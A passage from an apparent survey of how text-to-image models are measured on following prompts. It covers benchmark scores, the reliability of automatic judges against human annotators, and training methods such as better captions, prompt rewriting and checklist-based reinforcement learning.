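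| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| BAGEL | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |
| Average | 94.9 | 80.3 | 62.9 | 54.5 | 65.0 |

Many of the attribute errors were failures of binding.

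### Why whole prompts fail so often

If a model gets each atom right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n atoms of a prompt right with probability pⁿ. For Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, averaging pⁿ over GenEval 2's eight prompt sizes gives the 38% mentioned earlier, close to the 35.8% that the annotators found.

The match is weaker for prompts of a particular size. Kamath and colleagues report separate results for the original prompts, which allow a check on Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, with p = 0.844.

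| Atoms in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from pⁿ (%) | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Found by annotators (%) | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

The formula works well for prompts of up to six atoms but overestimates success on longer ones. Each figure is based on only 50 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap at ten atoms is larger. The annotators accepted two images there, while the formula predicts nine.

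Longer prompts contain harder atoms, but this doesn't explain the shortfall. A ten-atom prompt has at most three kinds of object, so at least seven of its atoms must be attributes, numbers or relations. For a prompt with three objects, three attributes, two numbers and two positions, multiplying Gemini's success rates for those kinds of atom still gives about 18%.

The success rate on long prompts most likely falls below pⁿ because the model gets each atom right less often when there are more of them. A success rate of 58% on four-atom prompts corresponds to 87% per atom, while 4% on ten-atom prompts corresponds to 72%. Correlation between errors would not explain the shortfall either. If a model leaves out the pigs, it also gets their colour and number wrong, so errors tend to fall in the same image. For a given number of errors, this leaves more images with none, which would put the success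 rate above pⁿ.

By the same formula, a modest improvement on atoms can matter a lot to users. If p rose from 0.853 to 0.95, the expected share of fully correct images would rise from 38% to 72% on GenEval 2, and from under 1% to 21% for a prompt with 30 requirements.

### Requests from real users

Arena-T2I Hard, which Ban and colleagues published in June 2026, consists of 310 prompts with an average of about thirty requirements each. People submitted the prompts to the comparison site between January and March of that year, and the researchers chose them by hand, looking for the longest ones with the most questions. The prompts average about 430 words, but a few very long ones raise that figure, and the median is closer to 290.

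Most requests on the site are much simpler. In a random sample of 10,000, the median prompt had 17 questions and 396 characters, or a little under 70 words, which is about as long as a DPG-Bench prompt. Arena-T2I Hard therefore tests the most demanding requests, and its scores probably understate how well models follow a typical user's prompts.

One prompt describes a portrait of a woman with two pupils in each iris, a lip ring and a tattoo with specific wording. Nano Banana Pro missed about 17 of the prompt's 74 requirements, including these three.

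The table shows the share of questions that each system passed in June 2026. The middle column covers the 21 prompts in which more than 30% of the questions are about written text.

| System | Arena-T2I Hard | Text-heavy prompts | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.855 | 0.906 | 0.970 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.881 | 0.965 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 0.744 | 0.970 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.817 | 0.956 |
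| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.800 | 0.954 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 0.750 | 0.954 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.959 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.961 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.602 | 0.947 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.471 | 0.947 |
| Ideogram V3 | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.894 |

Ten of the eleven systems score within 0.023 of one another on DPG-Bench. On Arena-T2I Hard, the scores of the same ten systems span 0.246, and the spread is even wider on the text-heavy prompts.

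These atom-level scores count each requirement separately. Even Nano Banana Pro fails an average of four or five requirements per prompt, so a fully correct image must be rare. If failures were independent, fewer than 1% of its images for 30-question prompts would meet every requirement. The real share may be higher because Ban and colleagues' dependency rule makes failures cluster.

Ban and colleagues also tested the open-weight FLUX.1 [dev], which scored 0.446. Their own training raised it to 0.529, about level with Ideogram V3.

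### Tests of particular abilities

The effect of prompt length is hard to study with ordinary benchmarks because longer prompts usually contain more requirements. TIIF-Bench therefore has a short and a long version of each prompt with the same core content. UniGenBench++ also has short and long versions, in both English and Chinese. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), Nvidia's report on its own image system, compiles UniGenBench++ scores for the English prompts. Every model with both scores did better on the long version. FLUX.2 [dev], for example, scored 84.8 on the short prompts and 90.3 on the long ones. This fits the finding that training on long captions makes models worse at short prompts. It also suggests that length alone doesn't make Arena-T2I Hard difficult. LPG-Bench uses even longer prompts, averaging more than 250 words.

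OneIG-Bench tests how well images match the prompt, again in English and Chinese, but it also covers text rendering, reasoning, style and the variety of a model's images. Its overall score therefore only partly measures faithfulness.

Two other benchmarks test only how well models render text in images. On LongText-Bench, nearly every model in Nvidia's comparison scores above 92 out of 100, so the benchmark is close to saturation. Scores still differ on CVTG-2K, which uses more complex arrangements of text. In November 2026, the open-weight SenseNova-U1.5 scored 94.8 on it, GPT Image 2 scored 90.0 and Nano Banana 2 scored 78.8.

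Scientific illustrations, which combine labels, objects and relations, remain difficult for models. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) measured how well models followed instructions for such illustrations. In June 2026, GPT Image 2 scored 0.664, Nano Banana Pro 0.629 and FLUX.2 [dev] 0.531.

FineGRAIN is more useful for finding out what a model gets wrong. It divides errors into 27 failure modes, so a developer can see whether a model needs work on counting or spelling, for example.

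WISE and R2I-Bench test knowledge and reasoning. For example, a prompt might ask for Einstein's favourite instrument without mentioning a violin. A picture of a piano would be unfaithful, but it wouldn't show whether the model failed to identify the instrument or was unable to draw a violin.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues on their GenOlympiad benchmark helps to separate these causes. GenOlympiad, from October 2026, has 801 prompts that the researchers and AI tools designed to be as hard as possible while software could still check the results. One prompt is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The software first runs easy checks, such as whether there are many dice, and gives zero to any image that fails one. The strict score is the percentage of images that also pass every hard check.

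GPT-Image-2.5's overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. On prompts that require a calculation, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8, so the image model could draw many of these pictures once another model had worked out what they should contain. On spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. The difficulty there seems to lie in the drawing, or at least in something that a better description doesn't fix. The choice of rewriter also matters, since PromptEnhancer, a specialised one, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

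Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, draw the picture by writing code for a web page. This method scored 40.5, well above every image generator, though its pictures were less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's. Code can place exactly 23 dice by repeating an instruction 23 times, but an image generator has no counter of this kind.

### How current models score

New models appear faster than researchers can test them. Google released Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) in February 2026, according to *KnowVis* (2026), a study of world knowledge in image models. GPT-Image-2.5 came out on 8 September, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and version 2.6 followed on 4 November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The November comparisons in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* and *WeLM-Image* still use GPT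 Image 2.

The table gives the newest scores on four benchmarks, all out of 100. The GenOlympiad scores are from October 2026. The others come from Nvidia's November 2026 compilation, which draws on other developers' reports and public leaderboards.

| Model | GenEval 2 (geometric mean) | GenOlympiad (strict) | OneIG-Bench (English) | CVTG-2K (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | – | 14.9 | – | – |
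| GPT Image 2 | 81 | 10.2 | 51.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen-Image 3.0 | 76 | – | 56.3 | – |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 68 | 15.1 | 55.3 | – |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59 | 23.9 | 58.3 | 77.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | – | 12.4 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 (open-weight) | 55 | – | 55.2 | 94.8 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (open-weight) | – | 3.5 | – | 89.3 |

Scores on GenEval 2 have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best automatic score among the eight models was 44.6, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GPT Image 2 now scores 81, and the open-weight SenseNova-U1.5 scores 55, which is also higher than all eight. The human result of 35.8% is for models from 2025, so it no longer reflects what the best systems can do.

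GPT Image 2's score of 81 is a geometric mean, which is higher than the share of images that people accept as fully correct. The difference was about 3 to 14 points across the eight models that Kamath and colleagues checked. If it is no larger for GPT Image 2, people would accept at least two-thirds of its images. This estimate is rough because the difference was widest for the strongest of the eight models.

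No model leads on every benchmark. GPT Image 2 scores far above Nano Banana Pro on GenEval 2 but far below it on GenOlympiad. GenEval 2 uses combinations of everyday objects, while many GenOlympiad prompts require the system to work something out before drawing. On the calculation prompts, Nano Banana Pro scored 38.1 and GPT Image 2 scored 5.6. Rewriting the same prompts helped GPT-Image-2.5 a lot, so the gap may have more to do with planning than with drawing.

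GPT Image 2 also has the lowest OneIG-Bench score in the table. That score partly measures variety, so a model can lose points for producing similar images each time, even if every image is faithful to the prompt.

Small differences between models mean little when the scores come from different reports. On the English part of LongText-Bench, Nano Banana Pro scores 97.6 in Nvidia's table and 91.4 in *WeLM-Image*. This six-point gap is larger than most differences between the leading models. When Nvidia's researchers found several scores for the same model, they used the lowest.

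A score may also measure a whole system, not just the image model. Nvidia's generator scored 31.7 on GenEval 2 by itself. It scored 52.6 when other models planned the picture, checked the result and prompted it for corrections, and 65.4 when GPT-6 filled those roles.

The gap between open-weight and commercial models depends on the task. Open-weight models match or beat commercial ones at rendering text, and the best of them are two or three points behind on WeGenBench. On GenEval 2, the gap is 26 points. On GenOlympiad, no open-weight model has a strict score above 3.5.

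The gap is narrower on Qwen-Image-Bench, which uses realistic design requests and also counts visual quality. In September 2026, *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 53.5 on the benchmark's English prompts and described it as the best result for an open-source model. By November, *WeLM-Image* listed 55.3 for a version of ERNIE-Image-Turbo that rewrites prompts, and 63.2 for GPT Image 2.

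## How far can the scores be trusted?

Software produced most of the scores in the last section. To test how reliable these scores are, researchers have people judge the same images and measure how often the people and the software agree.

### The human standard

People's answers depend on the question, so in their 2025 audit of GenEval, Kamath and colleagues asked about image quality separately from whether the image matched its prompt. To judge the match, they had three people answer yes or no for each image and took the majority answer.

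All three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the images. When they split two to one, one of the three pairs still agreed, so two annotators picked at random agreed about 90% of the time. Software that matched a single annotator on 90% of these images would do as well as another person.

GenEval's prompts are short, though. Yang, Gu and colleagues argue in *LongT2IBench* that one overall score is unreliable for a long prompt because annotators must keep too many details in mind. Their annotators judged each object, attribute and relation separately, and three more people reviewed the answers. The team then dropped images on which the reviewers strongly disagreed, along with sexual content and badly distorted pictures, leaving about 14,000 of 18,000. Removing disputed images makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also makes any metric look better than it would on everything a model produces.

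Some comparisons between images have no right answer. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit. If one image has no fruit and another has a blue shirt, annotators may disagree about which is worse without any of them being wrong. A metric that ranks such a pair differently from people isn't necessarily wrong either.

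### Benchmark drift

The GenEval audit collected 23,226 judgements. Eight models each generated one image per prompt for 553 prompts, and the six that could also use rewritten prompts generated a second set of images from those. Three people checked each image. The table gives the results for the original prompts, in percent.

| Model | GenEval's score | Human score | Difference (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
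| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | −9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −18 |

The software's scores were within about 3 points of people's scores for the two oldest models, which came out before GenEval. Its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points too low, and it ranked the model third when people ranked it first.

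Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that a fixed scoring method matches human judgments less and less as the models it scores change. They attribute the drift to newer models producing images unlike those that GenEval's object detector and its version of CLIP can handle reliably.

Better models would have widened the gap even if the software had stayed equally reliable. When GenEval came out, it matched people on 83% of images. Suppose it wrongly rejects 17% of correct images and wrongly accepts 17% of incorrect ones, whichever model made them. A model that gets 42.5% of images right would then score

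0.425 × 0.83 + 0.575 × 0.17 = 0.451

because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A model that gets 93.1% right would score only 0.784, since it produces many correct images for the software to reject and few incorrect ones for it to accept. The actual scores were 0.448 and 0.754. Constant error rates could therefore account for most of the gap, and the audit doesn't settle how much the newer images confuse the software.

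GenEval's low automatic scores hid its saturation. With rewritten prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from FLUX.1 [dev], BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while the automatic scores ranged from 79.6 to 87.2. Qwen-Image had the highest automatic score of the four but the lowest human acceptance rate. FLUX.1 [dev] was released in August 2024, so the benchmark was already close to saturated more than a year before the audit.

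Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval. The main problem with such small gains is probably that GenEval's software underrates some models much more than others. It scored BAGEL 9 points too low and Gemini 18 points too low, so a new model could gain 3 points just by drawing objects in a way that the detector recognizes more easily. Luck in the starting noise probably matters less. *Images Talk Back* (2026) generated six images for every GenEval prompt and reports a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between sets.

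### Do newer metrics agree with people?

Researchers often compare metrics using AUROC, the probability that a metric gives a randomly chosen image that people accepted a higher score than a randomly chosen image that they rejected. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. Kamath and colleagues tested metrics on GenEval 2 with Qwen3-VL as the judge and found an AUROC of 94.5% for the geometric-mean version of Soft-TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore's AUROC was 91.2%.

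Soft-TIFA had an advantage here, since the same team designed it for these prompts. Its lead over VQAScore also comes from the rewritten prompts, where VQAScore drops to 90.5%. On the original prompts, the two are within a point. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 points to every image's score would not change it. Soft-TIFA can therefore lead on this measure while scoring models well above the share of images that people accept.

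One strength of AUROC for studying drift is that it doesn't depend on the share of images that are correct, so a drop can't come from the arithmetic that lowers GenEval's scores for strong models. Kamath and colleagues calculated it for VQAScore with three generations of one family of judges, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each judge agreed well with people on image models older than itself and progressively less well on newer ones. The decline began at a different time for each judge, so subtler mistakes by later image models may contribute to it but wouldn't fully explain it.

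Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because its questions about single atoms are easier to answer from an unfamiliar kind of picture than one question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues think Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period.

These AUROC figures may overstate how well all the metrics work. GenEval 2 mixes prompts of three atoms, which models often get right, with prompts of ten, which they almost never get right. A metric could therefore separate many correct images from incorrect ones just by giving lower scores to images from longer prompts.

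T2IScoreScore, a test Saxon and colleagues built in 2024, avoids this by comparing images for the same prompt. It has 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images sorted by number of errors. For "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", a tree with lights but no bear has one error. A good metric should give lower scores as errors accumulate. The table shows how well three metrics did this, as a rank correlation multiplied by 100. The last column covers only errors that image models made without the researchers prompting for them.

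| Metric | All images | Models' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| TIFA, with GPT-4V as judge | 77.9 | 69.5 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph, with GPT-4V as judge | 79.6 | 73.0 |

CLIPScore performed almost as well as the newer methods on the image models' own mistakes, using roughly a millionth of the computation. The TIFA and DSG papers had each reported that their metric clearly outperformed CLIPScore on their own test images, so a metric's result on its developers' data is weak evidence that it will do as well elsewhere.

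Saxon and colleagues also found that CLIPScore was better than DSG at separating groups of images with different numbers of errors, scoring 90.7 against 84.2. This result is less convincing because the statistic ignores which group scored higher and the groups are small, averaging 3.4 images. CLIPScore almost never gives two images the same score, so it will appear to separate small groups partly by chance. The images also come from models no newer than Stable Diffusion XL, and the judges are just as old, so the test is weak evidence of how CLIPScore compares with the best judges of 2026.

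### Long prompts

Scores agree with people much less when prompts are long. In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) had 15 annotators compare pairs of images from 13 models for each of the 200 prompts in LPG-Bench. Excluding ties, this left 12,832 pairs, for which random guessing would pick the image the annotators preferred half the time.

The same paper proposes TIT-Score, in which a vision-language model describes the image and a second model compares the description with the prompt. LMM4LMM, the best of the earlier metrics, is a vision-language model trained to score images.

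| Metric | Pairs in the same order as people's (%) | Rank correlation with people across 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48.5 | −0.16 |
| VQAScore | 58.2 | 0.63 |
| LMM4LMM | 59.2 | 0.68 |
| TIT-Score | 59.3–66.4, depending on the describer | 0.93 |

CLIPScore, which can't process most of a 250-word prompt, did no better than guessing. It ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 second of the 13 models, while people ranked it twelfth.

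TIT-Score was wrong about at least a third of the pairs, but it nearly reproduced people's ranking of the models because its mistakes mostly cancelled out over 200 prompts. Mistakes that consistently favour one model, like those GenEval's software makes, would not cancel out.

Asking a vision-language model for a numeric score worked even worse, with one version of Qwen2.5-VL ordering only 4.1% of pairs correctly. Random guessing would have done far better, so the model presumably gave both items in most pairs the same score, and these ties were counted as errors.

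### Choosing between several images

Developers also use judges to pick the best of several images, either to show a user or to reward a model in training. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) reports that adding an irrelevant image can change the choice. In one example, the judge saw three images for a prompt and picked the one that people also ranked first. When the researchers added an image made for a different prompt, which the same judge had rated 1.1 out of 10, the judge switched to another of the original three.

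They tested this on five judges by adding fifty worse images, one at a time, to each set of three and counting the sets in which the winner depended on which image they had added. Some changes would happen anyway because judges are inconsistent, so they repeated the test with fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image. The share of sets in which the winner changed was 22 to 31 percentage points higher with the different images than with the copies. For Qwen3-VL-32B, it was 39.5% with the different images and 17.1% with the copies.

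The order of the images also mattered. When one judge compared eight images at once, shuffling them changed its first choice in 62.5% of cases.

Showing the judge two images at a time, in both orders, nearly removed the problem, reducing the extra effect of the fifty worse images to at most 1.4 points. But comparing eight images this way takes 56 calls to the judge, while showing them together takes one. The choices were also more stable but only somewhat better. On a set with human ratings, choosing in pairs achieved 38% of the improvement that would have come from always picking people's favourite, compared with 28% for showing all the images together.

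This affects any ranking in which a judge sees several models' images together, because adding a weak model could change which strong model wins. It doesn't apply directly to checklists or GenEval, which score one image at a time.

### Faithfulness and popularity

Public leaderboards, such as the arena from which Ban and colleagues took their prompts, replace the judge with voters. A common way to turn the votes into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength s such that

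P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, but the software fits all the votes at once, while Elo updates the ratings after each result.

Recraft V4 came 4th in Ban and colleagues' faithfulness ranking but 29th on the arena's full leaderboard, while HunyuanImage 3.0 came 10th and 15th. These positions exaggerate the contrast because the leaderboard lists at least 42 systems and the faithfulness ranking only 11. Recraft's arena rating was 1109 and HunyuanImage's was 1151. If the site uses the usual Elo scale, HunyuanImage would win only about 56% of votes between the two.

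The rankings also have much in common. The same three systems lead both, Ideogram V3 is last in both, and the rank correlation across the 11 systems is about 0.64.

Ban and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that runs the arena, conclude that voters sometimes put beauty ahead of following the prompt. *DynT2I-Eval*, which ranks 12 models separately on each, fits this view, with FLUX.2-klein-9B leading on matching the prompt and Z-Image-Turbo on perceptual quality. But different prompts may explain part of the gap between votes and checklist scores. The votes cover everything people type into the site, which is mostly much simpler than the 310 prompts in Arena-T2I Hard. A model might earn its votes by following ordinary requests well and still fail at a 400-word one. Comparing votes and checklists on the same images would separate the two explanations.

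Voters' standards can change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on language models that stayed the same during the study. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise was 1.4 points a month. Subtracting the trend in other unchanged models' votes reduced the rise to 0.19 points a month. If people judging images also become stricter, acceptance rates from 2023 and 2026 don't measure quite the same thing.

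### The case for automatic scoring

Automatic rankings can stay almost the same even when the software changes a lot. In Ban and colleagues' benchmark, switching to a different checklist writer lowered every system's score, but the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.991. The only change at the top was that Grok Imagine moved ahead of Nano Banana Pro by 0.001. For single prompts the correlation averaged only 0.67, so the two checklists often disagreed about which systems had handled a prompt best.

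This test changed the questions but kept the same judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which also makes errors. Ban and colleagues compared the judge's answers with a person's on 1,810 questions about 100 images, and 93.0% matched. Answering "yes" to every question would have matched 70%. All 100 images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so the 93.0% figure may not hold for the much newer systems in the ranking.

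A weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, recognised 99% of the requirements that images met but only 49% of those they missed. Such a judge's rankings can still be more reliable than its scores, as long as it makes errors at the same rate for every model. For example, it would give a model that meets 86% of its requirements a score of about 92%, and one that meets 52% a score of about 76%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk by about half, but the order is right.

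The choice of judge therefore matters, and developers can test it. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four judges with experts' labels on 2,400 outputs. Agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *KnowVis* reports that its judge matched people on about 98% of questions. This fell to 91% or 92% in a repeat run and with other judges, though no image model moved more than two places in the ranking.

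*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader defence of automatic scores. The study collected 20,000 human annotations of images from 14 models, with separate scores for matching the prompt, beauty, coherence and visual flaws. The automatic judge's rankings agreed with people's at a rate of up to 0.79, about as well as people agreed with one another. But the study found that people were still needed to identify what was wrong with an image.

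Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence that a score is right than agreement with people. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and vision-language models which of two images expressed a cultural value more strongly. The models agreed with each other on 74% of comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 54%. But the majority of people rated the images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, and the majority of models did so in only 5. The models shared a tendency to report differences that people didn't see. Judging cultural values is more subjective than counting objects in an image, but models that judge faithfulness could share tendencies like this too.

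### Comparisons the scores can support

The scores are most useful for comparing models on the same prompts, with the same checklist and a recent judge, when the gap between models is large. The gap needed depends partly on how much scores vary by chance. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), which tests written text in images, ran nine models three times on the same 200 prompts. Their average scores varied by 0.35 to 2.2 points out of 100, and two pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks. The judge's errors add further uncertainty, so a lead of 2 or 3 points isn't enough to call one model better.

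Even a real lead in average score can make little difference to a user. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) compared models on 1,000 prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 beat Stable Diffusion XL by more than 4 points on average VQAScore, but it scored higher on only about 60% of the prompts. PixArt-Sigma's average was about 1 point above Stable Diffusion XL's, a statistically significant difference, but it scored higher on 49% of the prompts and lower on 50%.

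Scores for single images are the least reliable. Zhang and Wan brightened each picture by one step out of 255, a change nobody can see. The average VQAScore changed by 0.44 points, but one image's score changed by more than 10. With DSG, the average change was 3 points and the largest was 50.

To measure progress over several years, researchers need to keep or generate images from the old models and score them alongside the new ones, because scores copied from earlier papers would mix real improvement with changes in the judge. To find out what share of a prompt a new model gets right, rather than whether it beats another model, people have to check a sample of its images, because a judge that was accurate on older models may not be as accurate on the new one.

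## How have models learned to follow prompts more closely?

Kamath and colleagues' audit of GenEval confirmed that newer models follow prompts more closely. It is harder to tell which changes caused the improvement, because developers usually make several at once. Zeng and colleagues complain that the makers of leading models publish few experiments that vary one thing at a time. Existing experiments of this kind cover training captions, text encoders, prompt rewriting, reasoning and reinforcement learning.

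### Better captions

A model can't learn details from a caption that omits them. Early training sets paired images with text from the web, often the "alt text" that websites attach to pictures. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues give the example of an image of a white bathtub with text that began "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Even accurate captions tended to omit the number, position and colour of objects and the wording of any visible text.

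Betker's team built a captioner for DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. The captioner is a language model that takes CLIP's vector for an image and predicts a description one token at a time. The team trained it further on a small set of long descriptions that covered backgrounds, colours, styles and visible text, then used it to write a new caption for every image in the training set.

To test the effect, the researchers trained three identical models on the same images. One was trained only on the original captions, and the other two on 95% machine-written captions, short for one and long for the other. Those two scored slightly higher than the first when the researchers compared images with human captions, and much higher when they used long machine-written ones. The scores came from CLIPScore, which is a poor test of whether a model puts the right colour on the right object.

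DALL-E 3 was trained on the same mixture, with 95% long captions from the captioner and 5% captions written by people. The human captions were included to keep the model from depending on the captioner's quirks, such as always starting with "a". The captioner was unreliable about which object was to the left of another, and this weakness still carried over to DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 was also larger than the test models and had other improvements, so Betker and colleagues warn against attributing its whole lead over DALL-E 2 to the captions.

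Longer captions help only if they contain more information about the picture. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 study of text conditioning, measured this information by how much easier a caption becomes to predict once a vision-language model sees the image:

information = Σ [log P(token | image, earlier tokens) − log P(token | earlier tokens)]

A word like "the" is about as predictable without the image as with it, so it adds almost no information, while "seven" adds a lot if the picture shows seven sheep. The researchers trained a separate model on each of 15 caption styles, using the same images and amount of computation. The more information the captions contained, the lower the model's final training error, with a correlation of −0.98. Making ordinary prose longer left the error almost unchanged, because the extra words elaborated on things already mentioned.

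Structured captions did lower the error. A structured caption is a form with a separate entry for each object, listing its attributes and position, plus entries for the scene and the relations between objects. Chen's team then trained two versions of Qwen-Image and its prompt writer on the same images with the same budget, one with prose captions and one with structured captions. The geometric-mean score on GenEval 2 was 56.2 with prose and 72.5 with structured captions. The structured captions were better organised but also contained more information, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Each of the 15 models was also trained only once, and all of them shared one architecture.

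### Stronger text encoders

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) compares the text encoder to a sensor because the image generator can't recover any part of the prompt that the encoder discards. Developers usually keep the encoder frozen, so training the generator doesn't fix the problem. In one example, two prompts ask for a dragon and a phoenix in paper-cut style, and the only difference is that one includes the Chinese character for "and". Adding that character breaks up a familiar four-character idiom, and the model produces a markedly different picture although the meaning is the same.

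This helps to explain the move from CLIP to language models, but a larger encoder doesn't always improve results. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared different sizes of the language models Qwen2 and Gemma2 as encoders. Larger versions did better overall, though some skills in combining objects, attributes and relations barely improved. Zeng and colleagues found that larger encoders did not necessarily do better. Their strongest results came from T5Gemma, a descendant of T5, which outperformed newer general-purpose language models. They tested on small, low-resolution images, so the ranking might change in a full-sized system.

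How the encoder connects to the generator also matters. With the same encoder, Zeng's team got a LongText-Bench score of 0.211 when the text entered through cross-attention layers, and 0.439 when text and image shared one sequence but had separate weights. Adding a second encoder to the cross-attention version raised its score to as much as 0.303. Zeng's team concluded that one strong encoder with a larger adapter (the layers that convert its output for the generator) can work better than several encoders.

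### Prompt rewriting

Rewriting makes the short prompts people type more like the long captions that some models train on, and those models have more to gain from it. Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the DrawBench prompts and used a vision-language model to check the images against the original prompts. The share judged correct rose from 70.4% to 81.0% for DALL-E 3, which was trained on long captions, but only from 49.0% to 52.4% for DALL-E 2.

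Rewriting prompts helps some models more than others. Kamath and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts in GenEval 2. The share that FLUX.1 [dev] followed in full rose from 15.3% to 29.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's score hardly changed. On the easier prompts of the original GenEval, rewriting raised FLUX.1 [dev]'s score from 73.1% to 95.3%. The image model itself was unchanged, so much of its apparent inability to draw these scenes was sensitivity to how the prompts described them.

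Rewriting prompts helps more when a more capable language model does it. Chen and colleagues had language models of six sizes, none specially trained for the task, write structured prompts for the same image model. The score on GenEval++, a harder variant of GenEval, rose from 46.4% with a 0.8-billion-parameter language model to 86.8% with a 397-billion-parameter one. Progress in general-purpose language models can therefore improve prompt-following even if the image model stays the same.

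Developers also train models specifically to rewrite prompts. In *Qwen-Image-PE* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had a model describe well-designed images in detail, then trained a rewriter to produce each description from a short request. The table shows how several rewriters affected the performance of the image model Qwen-Image-2.1 on two parts of Qwen-Image-Bench.

| Rewriter | Match with the request | Aesthetics |
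|---|---|---|
| None | 54.59 | 54.47 |
| GPT-5.5, no special training | 62.11 | 61.60 |
| Qwen-Image-PE, 9 billion parameters | 60.72 | 62.48 |
| Qwen-Image-PE, 397 billion parameters | 62.63 | 64.50 |

A general-purpose model could provide nearly all of the improvement in following prompts. The special training mostly made the pictures more attractive, which was its main purpose.

### Reasoning before drawing

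Some systems work out what the picture should contain before they draw it. BAGEL, an open model, can write out its reasoning first. In figures that Chen and colleagues compiled, this raised its GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.88 and its score on WISE, which tests world knowledge, from 0.52 to 0.70. The larger gain on WISE makes sense, since a prompt for Einstein's favourite instrument requires an inference, unlike a prompt for a red bus.

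Reasoning also improved the structured prompts from every size of language model that Chen's team tested except the smallest. That model often got stuck repeating itself and never produced a usable prompt. The researchers then let their trained prompt writer revise its prompts after a judge had inspected the image. Allowing up to eight rounds of revision raised the score for how well the image matched the request from 9.05 to 9.31 out of ten. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, and the system used 2.3 rounds on average.

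### Reinforcement learning from checklists

In ordinary training, a model learns from captioned images. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own images and learns from their scores. Ban and colleagues use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which one step works as follows:

1. The model generates 24 images for the same prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. A vision-language model answers the prompt's checklist for each image, and the share of questions passed becomes the image's reward, r.
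3. The software compares each reward with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ to get the image's advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ.
4. It adjusts the model so that the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage become more likely, and those behind images with a negative advantage become less likely.

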